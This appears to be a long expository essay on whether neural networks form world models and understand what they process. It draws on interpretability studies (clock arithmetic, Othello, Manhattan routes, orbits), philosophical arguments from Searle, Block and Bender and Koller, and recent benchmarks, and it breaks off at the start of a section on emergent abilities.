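The clearest finding in Othello is that the network represents the state of the board. Researchers have also found a compact rule in a network trained on modular addition, the kind people do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Small networks that learn it can show grokking, in which they first memorise their training examples and, much later, abruptly begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers discovered this effect by accident. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who also led the linear study of Othello, worked out with Lawrence Chan and others how one such network does the addition.

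The network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, the steps are:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. Nine becomes 270° and five becomes 150°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for nine and (−0.87, 0.5) for five.
2. Combine the angles with the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

   cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

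   sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The full sum is 420°, but cosines and sines repeat every 360°, so the extra turn has no effect.
3. Give each possible answer, at angle c, the score cos(a + b − c). The score is 1 if the angles match and lower otherwise. The number two is at 60°, so it gets the highest score.

But one and three score nearly as high, at 0.87, so the network does the same calculation at several speeds and adds up the scores. At 150° per hour, nine becomes 270° and five becomes 30° after full turns are dropped. Their sum is 300°, which is again the angle for two.

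| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads the next-best answers by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and Chan studied used a 113-hour clock and five speeds. Removing the components for those speeds ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm, so it evidently relied on this rule.

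The network had trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums and had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually developed the rotation rule, but its answers to new sums hardly improved. Then the memorised answers faded and performance on new sums rose sharply. Training included a small penalty on large weights, which favoured the rule because memorising requires additional weights for every sum, whereas the rule handles all of them with the same few components. Beckmann and Queloz report that a network's internal complexity typically falls during this transition.

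The rule is still narrow, because this network has no input for a 114th hour, just as Hinton's had none for a 25th relative. Ziqian Zhong and others found that networks of a slightly different design can learn a different rule, averaging the two points on the circle instead of rotating one by the other. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models relied on a collection of heuristics for ordinary arithmetic, each covering some of the problems.

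### A street map that could not exist

Li and colleagues counted how often the most probable next move was legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can score well on this measure while ignoring the board. In its example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

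The walker on five squares shows what such a measure misses. From both the third and the fourth square, the next move can be L or R, so the next move cannot distinguish them. Longer continuations can, since R R is legal only from the third square and L L L only from the fourth. Vafa and colleagues compare the shortest continuations that truly distinguish two states with those that distinguish them according to the network. They calculate two figures:

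- recall, the share of the true differences that the network reproduces;
- precision, the share of the network's supposed differences that are real.

If two sequences lead to the same state, there should be no difference at all, and any that the network makes is an error.

They applied this method to taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street network they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the rides' starting points and destinations, then trained transformers to predict the next turn. The transformers did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

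The stricter tests showed that the networks treated the same intersection inconsistently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Part of this strangeness comes from the method, because even one wrong turn has to appear on the map as a street. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. This is stronger evidence that they lacked an accurate map, because with one they could have planned a new route from wherever the detour led.

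### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also acts on everything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

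According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which made sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

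They also tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each received a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the models were not told that the values were forces. These models are also now far behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

One objection to the main experiment is that predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, so training did little to make the network represent that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection. They gave the network two force values from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again got a nonsensical formula.

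Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only partly, and a circular orbit therefore came out as a blurred cloud of points. A network that cannot represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

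They therefore trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with a little noise in the inputs so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits more accurately, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, the result was the other way round. A short formula for small time steps explains why:

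next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions must therefore calculate something equivalent to the force, whereas one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it. Fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues show that a network can miss Newton's law and still learn a coherent model of orbits, namely Kepler's. They do not show that the network in the 2025 study had such a model, since that network's map of space was poor. They also made the problem easier by having all their planets orbit the same sun. The suns in the earlier study had different masses, which cannot be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues limited their networks to two positions because they already knew the form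 of Newton's law. Their evidence for what the networks learned comes from probes, not from edits or new tasks.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four tasks differ in how much a compact model improves prediction. In modular addition, one short rule gives every answer, and the penalty on weights discouraged memorising. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but nearly every prediction depends on the same 64 squares, so tracking them helps throughout. No short rule generates the streets of Manhattan, so a network has to learn them more or less one by one, and a mistake about a street that few routes use barely raises the training loss. Two compact models can predict orbits, and nothing in training favours the one that physicists consider deeper.

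The training data also matter, even when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 real Othello games, mostly between experts, and its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, in later, stricter tests this network could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid, much as the taxi networks failed when given detours. The cause may be that random games contain a wider range of positions, including bad ones that experts mostly avoid. But there were also far fewer expert games, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

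Finally, a network can pass one test and fail another. Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 labelled examples. A network that sorts games by their boards should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. This was no better than a transformer without that training. It also tended to give different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves, so it had apparently learned to group positions by what mattered for its original task.

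The transformer did better on more natural questions. When the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. It could therefore use information about the board for a new task, even though it did not group positions by board when the labels were random. A person who knows Othello would pass both tests, so the random labels reveal a real difference between the network and a person. But the edits still show that the network uses a board to choose its moves.

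All these experiments require a complete description of the true states, such as every board position or street, and nobody has one for most of what people write about. Researchers can still edit particular representations in large language models or change a task in ways the training data are unlikely to cover, but they can seldom check a whole world model.

### Whether a matching structure is enough

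Some researchers find structures in large language models that match structures in the world, and infer that the models represent the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines this inference. In a structural correspondence, relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among the external things they are paired with. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained on text give similar vectors to the names of similar colours. The match with a standard map of colour perception was modest but too strong to be chance. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which a model's activations follow the order of historical events.

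Williams argues that such a match is not enough for representation, because matches are everywhere. The pages of a 365-page novel match the days of a year in number and order. The novel does not represent the year, though it could if someone used it as a diary. On the account Williams describes, an internal structure represents something only if the system uses the match to carry out a task and the match explains its success. In a standard example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. If the rat uses these connections to plan a route, it should go wrong where they do not fit the layout of the places.

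The Othello board meets this condition well. Edits show that the network uses the board, and a wrong disc on the internal board leads to moves that are illegal on the real one. The rotation rule also meets the condition, because its angles repeat the way the numbers on a clock do and the network needs them to get the sum right. The evidence for the ellipses that Liu and colleagues found is weaker because it comes only from probes.

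Williams raises a further difficulty for language models. Even if a model uses its arrangement of colour words, the arrangement might help only because it matches how people use those words. Its match with the colours themselves would then be a by-product of how people's use of colour words reflects the way colours look. To show that the model represents colours, researchers would have to find a task in which its success depends on the colours and not just on the words. That is hard when all its inputs and outputs are text. Williams still sees a real possibility that such models represent the world beyond language.

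## What understanding is, and whether these networks have it

People can disagree about whether a network understands anything even when it has concepts and a model of some situation. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about what "understand" means.

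### Four notions of understanding

Suppose a student understands why ice floats. At least four things are normally true of her, and each corresponds to a different notion of understanding:

- Reliable ability on new cases: she can answer questions she has not met before, such as whether a full bottle of water will crack in the freezer.
- Grasp of connections: she sees that ice floats and bottles crack for the same reason, because water expands when it freezes.
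- Grounded meaning: her word "ice" is connected with ice, and not only with other words.
- Conscious grasp: she is aware of understanding, which feels different from reciting a sentence she cannot follow.

Everyday speech has little need to separate these because they usually occur together in people. They might not in a machine, and each requires different evidence.

| Notion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
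|---|---|---|
| Reliable ability | Right answers to unfamiliar questions, on repeated tries | Errors after small changes in wording or setting |
| Grasp of connections | One internal mechanism that serves many cases, and right answers about what would happen if things were different | A separate mechanism or memorised answer for each case |
| Grounded meaning | Words that guide correct responses to objects, pictures or running programs | Success only where other text is enough |
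| Conscious grasp | No agreed test | No agreed test |

Many philosophers who study understanding favour some version of the second notion. Beckmann and Queloz trace it from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote of "seeing connections", to recent work by Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm. On this view, someone who understands does not just know facts but can also cope with new circumstances and work out what would follow if the facts were different, as the student could if asked what would happen to lakes in winter if ice sank.

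*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that understanding language does not require consciousness. People who think it does would say that an unconscious system can process language usefully but not understand it. This dispute is partly about how to use the word "understanding", so experiments on networks could not fully settle it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of Chinese books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows rules that tell him which characters to copy out in reply, going only by their shapes. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but, as Bender and Koller (2020) summarise the story in *Climbing towards NLU*, no understanding happens anywhere inside it. The argument runs as follows:

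1. The man carries out the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument applies to neural networks as well as to symbolic programs, because the man could do a network's arithmetic by hand. If he did one multiplication a second without rest, he would need about 440 years to produce one token with a model of 14 billion weights, such as the Qwen3 model in Greene's compression test.

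The best-known reply is that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands the language either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man must understand whatever the memorised system understands, which is the point in dispute. Intuition is also a poor guide here, because we picture a man with some books rather than a process of billions of steps.

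In another reply, critics proposed connecting the room to cameras and mechanical limbs, so that the symbols would have causes and effects in the world. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. When critics proposed that the program simulate every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker, he replied that the man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand anything. Searle believed that understanding depends on the biological powers of brains, which a simulation lacks. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that such a complete copy would understand nothing has a reason to doubt his argument.

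The man in Searle's Chinese room most clearly lacks conscious grasp. The room has reliable ability, because Searle stipulates it. Whether the room grasps connections depends on its rules, which Searle leaves almost entirely unspecified.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block described an extreme possibility, an imaginary machine with a table that lists a sensible reply for every course a conversation of limited length could take. The machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the listed reply.

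1. The number of possible conversations of a given length is finite, so a table could in principle cover them all.
2. Within that length, the machine would behave exactly like someone who understands.
3. The machine only looks up entries, so it does not understand.
4. Therefore, behaving like someone who understands is not enough for understanding.

Someone who thinks understanding is reliable ability could reply that the machine never faces a new case, because its builders have already answered everything. This is a good reply, but it means that behaviour alone is not enough to judge understanding, since we can't tell whether a case is new to a system without knowing something about what the system has stored.

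The usual objection is that nobody could build such a machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. Block was arguing about what is possible in principle, so the objection does not refute him, but it does show that behaviour can be good evidence without being proof. A network with a few billion weights that holds sensible conversations on unfamiliar subjects cannot be looking up its replies in a table, so it must exploit some regularities, though these might be crude and mixed with a good deal of memorised text.

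Beckmann and Queloz report that sceptics see language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. Testing that view requires looking at how a network arrives at its answers.

### The argument that form is not enough

Bender and Koller base their case on what a language model has to learn from. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it, which they call a communicative intent. To understand "Open the window!" is to work out from the words that the speaker wants someone to open a particular window. They argue as follows:

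1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the third premise with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. They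 think the octopus would fail here because it cannot connect the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

They sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give A much better advice. They expected that an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, which has turned out to be a poor guide to what networks can do. But the chatbots' better advice about the bear does not refute the argument, because today's chatbots learn from more than form.

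Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in English-speaking families learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person but not from a recording. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what can be learned from text at all, since a network trains on far more language than any child hears and learns in a different way.

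A more serious difficulty is that hardly any behaviour would count against Bender and Koller's argument. Programs can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without paired translations. Bender and Koller concede that if such programs became as accurate as ones trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict them, but they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is consistent, but their claim then concerns grounded meaning and is little help in predicting what a text-trained model will be able to do.

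### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the second premise. They argue that a word's meaning depends mainly on how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. For example, someone who knows what postage stamps are for could recognise something as a stamp even if it were made of clear glass, too small to see, larger than a house or only online, so the concept's relations to letters, payment and delivery fix what the word refers to. Scientific terms work similarly. Nobody learns the word "force" by having a force pointed out, and the equation force = mass × acceleration gives the word much of its meaning.

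A model can learn relations of this kind from text. Once it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that someone can deliver them, it has part of the concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell whether a model has meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, Bender and Koller's argument can't settle the question, because it rests entirely on the training data.

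*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this reply even for the word "and", to which the theory applies most naturally. According to the theory, a speaker means "and" by the word if she infers A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A together with B. The paper claims that the word is still meaningless when a language model produces it. This is hard to accept if the system reliably makes those inferences, because "and" doesn't name an object that the system could be cut off from.

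A better objection is that a conceptual role includes more than similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier work by Millière and Buckner, notes that Piantadosi and Hill cite matches between networks' vectors and people's judgments of similarity, but that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from what. Knowing that two words have similar vectors doesn't tell us anything about the inferences a model will draw. The theory may also need a link to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* holds that even a meaning that consists in inferences has to connect with action and with perception, as when someone points and says "this is a cat".

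Another reply is that words must refer to things, but a speaker doesn't need her own contact with those things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having encountered either, because they belong to a community that has long used these names. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. But a parrot that repeats "Peano" does not refer to him, so defenders of this reply must explain what makes something a member of the community. A model that can use the name in arguments and correct mistakes about Peano is a better candidate than the parrot, but it is unclear whether these abilities are enough for membership.

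### What remains of the premise about form

The first premise, that language models learn only from form, was a fair description of GPT-2. Bender and Koller defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, which makes the premise true by definition. The leading chatbots of 2026 are not language models in this sense, so the argument does not apply to them.

Bender and Koller named several kinds of data that could supply what form lacks, and developers now use most of them. They thought it absurd to expect a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Current models train on pictures together with text about them, and often answer such questions correctly. Bender and Koller also suggested using records of conversations that showed whether each one had succeeded.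 Reinforcement learning from people's ratings of answers provides something close to this, because a rating depends partly on whether the answer did what the user wanted.

Their other example was a model trained on all the Java programs on a public website but never shown one running. They held that a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the code alone does not show. They accepted that the collection would include unit tests, which state what output another program should give, but thought a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Networks seem not to need this. In the experiments by Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output of short programs. Later training methods also run the code a model writes and reward the model if the result is correct, so it learns from what its programs do.

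The premise therefore remains roughly true of a base model trained only on text, apart from such things as unit tests. It also remains true of particular subjects in models with richer training. Such a model's grasp of Java is now well grounded by Bender and Koller's standard, and its grasp of "dog" is at least partly grounded in pictures, but nothing comparable connects the word "toothache" to the pain. Searle would say that pictures and test results reach the model only as more numbers. Bender and Koller cannot say this, since they accept such data as a source of meaning.

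### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz treat concepts, facts and principles as three tiers of understanding, each of which connects more than the one below:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts in facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can be fixed in the weights, or change with the input, as the board does in the network trained on Othello.
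- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as the rotation rule does in the network that learned addition on a clock.

They do not count every general mechanism as a principle. Transformers often contain an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, the induction head helps the model predict "Jordan" after a later "Michael". An earlier part of the network marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael", and the induction head finds that mark and copies the token. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but it does not explain or unify any facts.

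According to Beckmann and Queloz, the clock network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because its rule is correct, unifies many sums and handles new ones. But a pocket calculator also adds by a general rule, and few people would say it understands addition. The network found its rule itself, but how a system acquired a rule seems to matter less than what it can do with it. A person who understands addition can connect it with counting, subtraction and sharing a bill. The network can't, so its principled understanding, if it has any, is confined to one kind of sum.

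Large models have many more connections, but also many more mechanisms for each task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92 while others compute the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely answers, and the name separately makes basketball more likely. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

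Cruder mechanisms in a network sometimes override better ones. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People have a similar bias. According to Beckmann and Queloz, however, people differ from the models because they can notice and override their shortcuts, and because they try to explain as much as possible with few principles.

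In 2025, Merullo and colleagues tried to separate the components a model uses for many inputs from those it needs for only a few. They measured how much small changes to the weights raised the loss, averaged over many texts. Components that could be changed with little effect on this average were likely to serve special cases. When the researchers removed them, the models largely lost the ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. They could mostly still reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given. So something like Block's table exists inside language models, but much of their reasoning does not depend on it.

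This mixture of mechanisms makes it harder to infer understanding from success, because a right answer could come from a principle, from several rough heuristics that happen to agree, or from memory. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that people should not trust a model as they would trust a person who gave the same answers.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Suppose that everyone who misunderstood haiku, which have lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, either thought the pattern was 5, 8, 5 or accepted any poem of three lines. Asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku would then expose them all, because they would all say yes.

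An interpretation of a concept is any function f that labels each possible use as valid (1) or invalid (0), whether or not the labels are right. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of them is f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f\* elsewhere. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In the haiku example, a model that accepted only poems about nature could correctly reject the test poem because it was about trains, even if the model couldn't count syllables.

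To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. In further tests, the models judged examples they had written and graded their own answers to related questions. The paper doubles some of its error rates so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing.

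| Task | Published rate | Actual share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples, after a correct definition | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging their own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading their own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

These rates are high, given that the models could nearly always define the concepts. Later results improved only modestly when the models had to make some correct classifications as well as give a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues infer that the models misunderstand some concepts and also represent them incoherently.

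The study did not measure how people perform on the same tasks, so its results do not show that people don't show this pattern. Instead, it relies on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would supposedly not make. But many students can define the sunk-cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story, and writing a Shakespearean sonnet is much harder than describing one. Some tasks also depend on the sounds of words, which a text model can learn only indirectly. The two self-checking tests also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their own examples most often, but they were among the three or four best at grading their own answers. If both tests measured the coherence of a model's concepts, their rankings should agree better.

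The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the rates. The argument about exams is less dated because it requires only that models can go wrong in ways that people do not, whatever the exact rates. If they can, a good definition from a model is much weaker evidence of understanding than one from a student.

### Easy questions and hard theorems

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, tests recent models on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would seem absurd in such a capable system. The exam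 is therefore a search for weak points and does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every variant in every family. When they had to answer all the variants correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest models did far worse, and one passed fewer than a fifth of the families.

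Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This also qualifies the answer to Bender and Koller, because current models do connect words with pictures but are least reliable when doing so.

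People no longer clearly outperform models at everyday reasoning in text. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions, many of them trick questions. The benchmark's organisers long reported that people beat every model, but they have now crossed out that claim.

Mathematical research is at the other extreme. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. By November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues also mention a version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the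 equations of fluid flow.

These results are the best behavioural evidence that AI systems can do more than reproduce what people have written. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no model could have memorised one. Persuasive wording does not help either, because Lean rejects any proof with even one invalid step. A system with a proof checker also could not find a long proof by trying steps blindly, because just ten options at each of 100 steps would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. It has to judge which steps are promising, and that requires sensitivity to how mathematical ideas are connected.

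Lack of contact with the physical world also matters less in mathematics. Nobody can see or touch prime numbers, and Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds. However, we cannot tell from a proof whether the system found it through a few general principles or thousands of specialised tricks, and a proof is no evidence either way about consciousness.

### Whether uneven performance counts against understanding

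A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also count coffee mugs, but a model with the first ability may lack the second. Whether such a gap shows a lack of understanding depends on where it lies.

A gap in ability between subjects shows very little about understanding. A mathematician with poor eyesight might miscount the mugs in a photograph, but that wouldn't cast doubt on her mathematics. Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found were visual, so they are evidence about how models see, but hardly any about how models understand mathematics. The errors count only against the idea that models follow the human pattern, in which anyone who can do the hard task can also do the easy one.

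Defining a concept and then misapplying it is a more serious failure, because applying a concept is part of understanding it, but what the failure shows depends on its cause. If GPT-4o chose a word that did not rhyme because it had poor information about pronunciation, it could still have understood what a rhyme scheme is. If it produced the definition and the poem by separate, unconnected mechanisms, it lacked the connection that understanding the concept requires. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so only further experiments or an examination of the model's internals could distinguish them.

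A model that answers the same question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others is unreliable by definition. Its inconsistency is weaker evidence against its ability, because it evidently has some way of getting the answer right. People also make slips, but they often notice and correct them when asked to check. A model that has a better mechanism but keeps relying on a cruder one, even after checking its work, understands less well than one that can correct itself.

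The unevenness also limits what anyone can infer from a model's success. A few hard questions can show how well a person knows a whole subject, but a model's proof in number theory is good evidence about similar proofs and much weaker evidence about anything else.

### A verdict for each notion

If understanding means reliable ability on new cases, the leading models understand a great deal of mathematics, programming and ordinary text, but understand pictures less well. How much they understand depends on the subject and on how much reliability one demands. Block's machine shows only that a system can have this kind of understanding without having the others.

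If understanding is a grasp of connections, these networks have some of it. The evidence is direct for particular features and for small networks that follow a rule, and indirect but substantial for mathematical research. Block's machine, which looks up stored replies, is a poor description of these networks. However, nobody has shown that a large model's knowledge of any whole subject rests on a few principles, and the mixture of mechanisms in these models suggests that much of it does not.

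The argument from form against grounded meaning no longer applies to models that learn from pictures, ratings and running programs. Their words about code are well grounded, those about visible things partly grounded, and those about bodily feelings hardly grounded at all. Whether a model trained only on text has meanings depends on whether conceptual role or membership of a linguistic community is enough for meaning, which philosophers have not settled. The case for conceptual role is good for words like "and" or "prime" and weaker for "toothache".

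If understanding must be conscious, nobody knows whether these networks understand, because a conscious system and an unconscious one could give the same proofs and contain the same features. Searle's argument relies on an intuition about the man in the room, so it does not show that a network lacks consciousness. At most, it shows that running the right program would not guarantee consciousness.

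## Abilities that nobody planned

Developers train a base model only to predict text, and then find that it can also translate, write programs or follow instructions. Researchers often call such abilities "emergent". *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, in Communications of the ACM, uses the word for abilities that are unexpected, have sources that are hard to discern, and go beyond the purpose of the models' training. An ability can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Some researchers use "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that appear only in larger models.

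### Five ways of being unplanned

Suppose a network trained on recipes turns out to convert ounces into grams. Someone who calls this ability emergent or serendipitous might mean any of five things:

- Nobody designed it in. No programmer wrote a rule for converting units.
- Nobody aimed at it. The developers wanted recipes and gave no thought to conversions.
- Someone discovered it by accident. A cook typed in a list in ounces for some other reason and got one in grams.
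- Nobody predicted it.
- Nobody could have predicted it, even in principle. No study of the data, the network's design or smaller networks would have shown that the ability was coming.

Nobody designs most of what a neural network does, including what its developers most want it to do. An ability that nobody predicted may still have been predictable. For example, if many of the recipes in a network's training data gave quantities in two units, anyone who looked through them could have guessed that the network would learn to convert between the units.

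Serendipity describes how people make a discovery. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) traces the word to the English writer Horace Walpole, who took it from a fairy tale about three princes who made discoveries "by accidents & sagacity". In modern accounts, too, someone comes across information by chance and has the insight to see its value. For example, Spencer Silver of 3M was working on glue for aeroplanes in 1968 when he made one that peeled off easily. Nobody was sure what to do with it until Arthur Fry used it for a sticky bookmark in 1973, and Post-it notes followed in 1980. If an accident instead leads people to something they were already looking for, the discovery is "pseudoserendipity", a term Corneli and colleagues take from a historical study by Roberts.

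### How people found them

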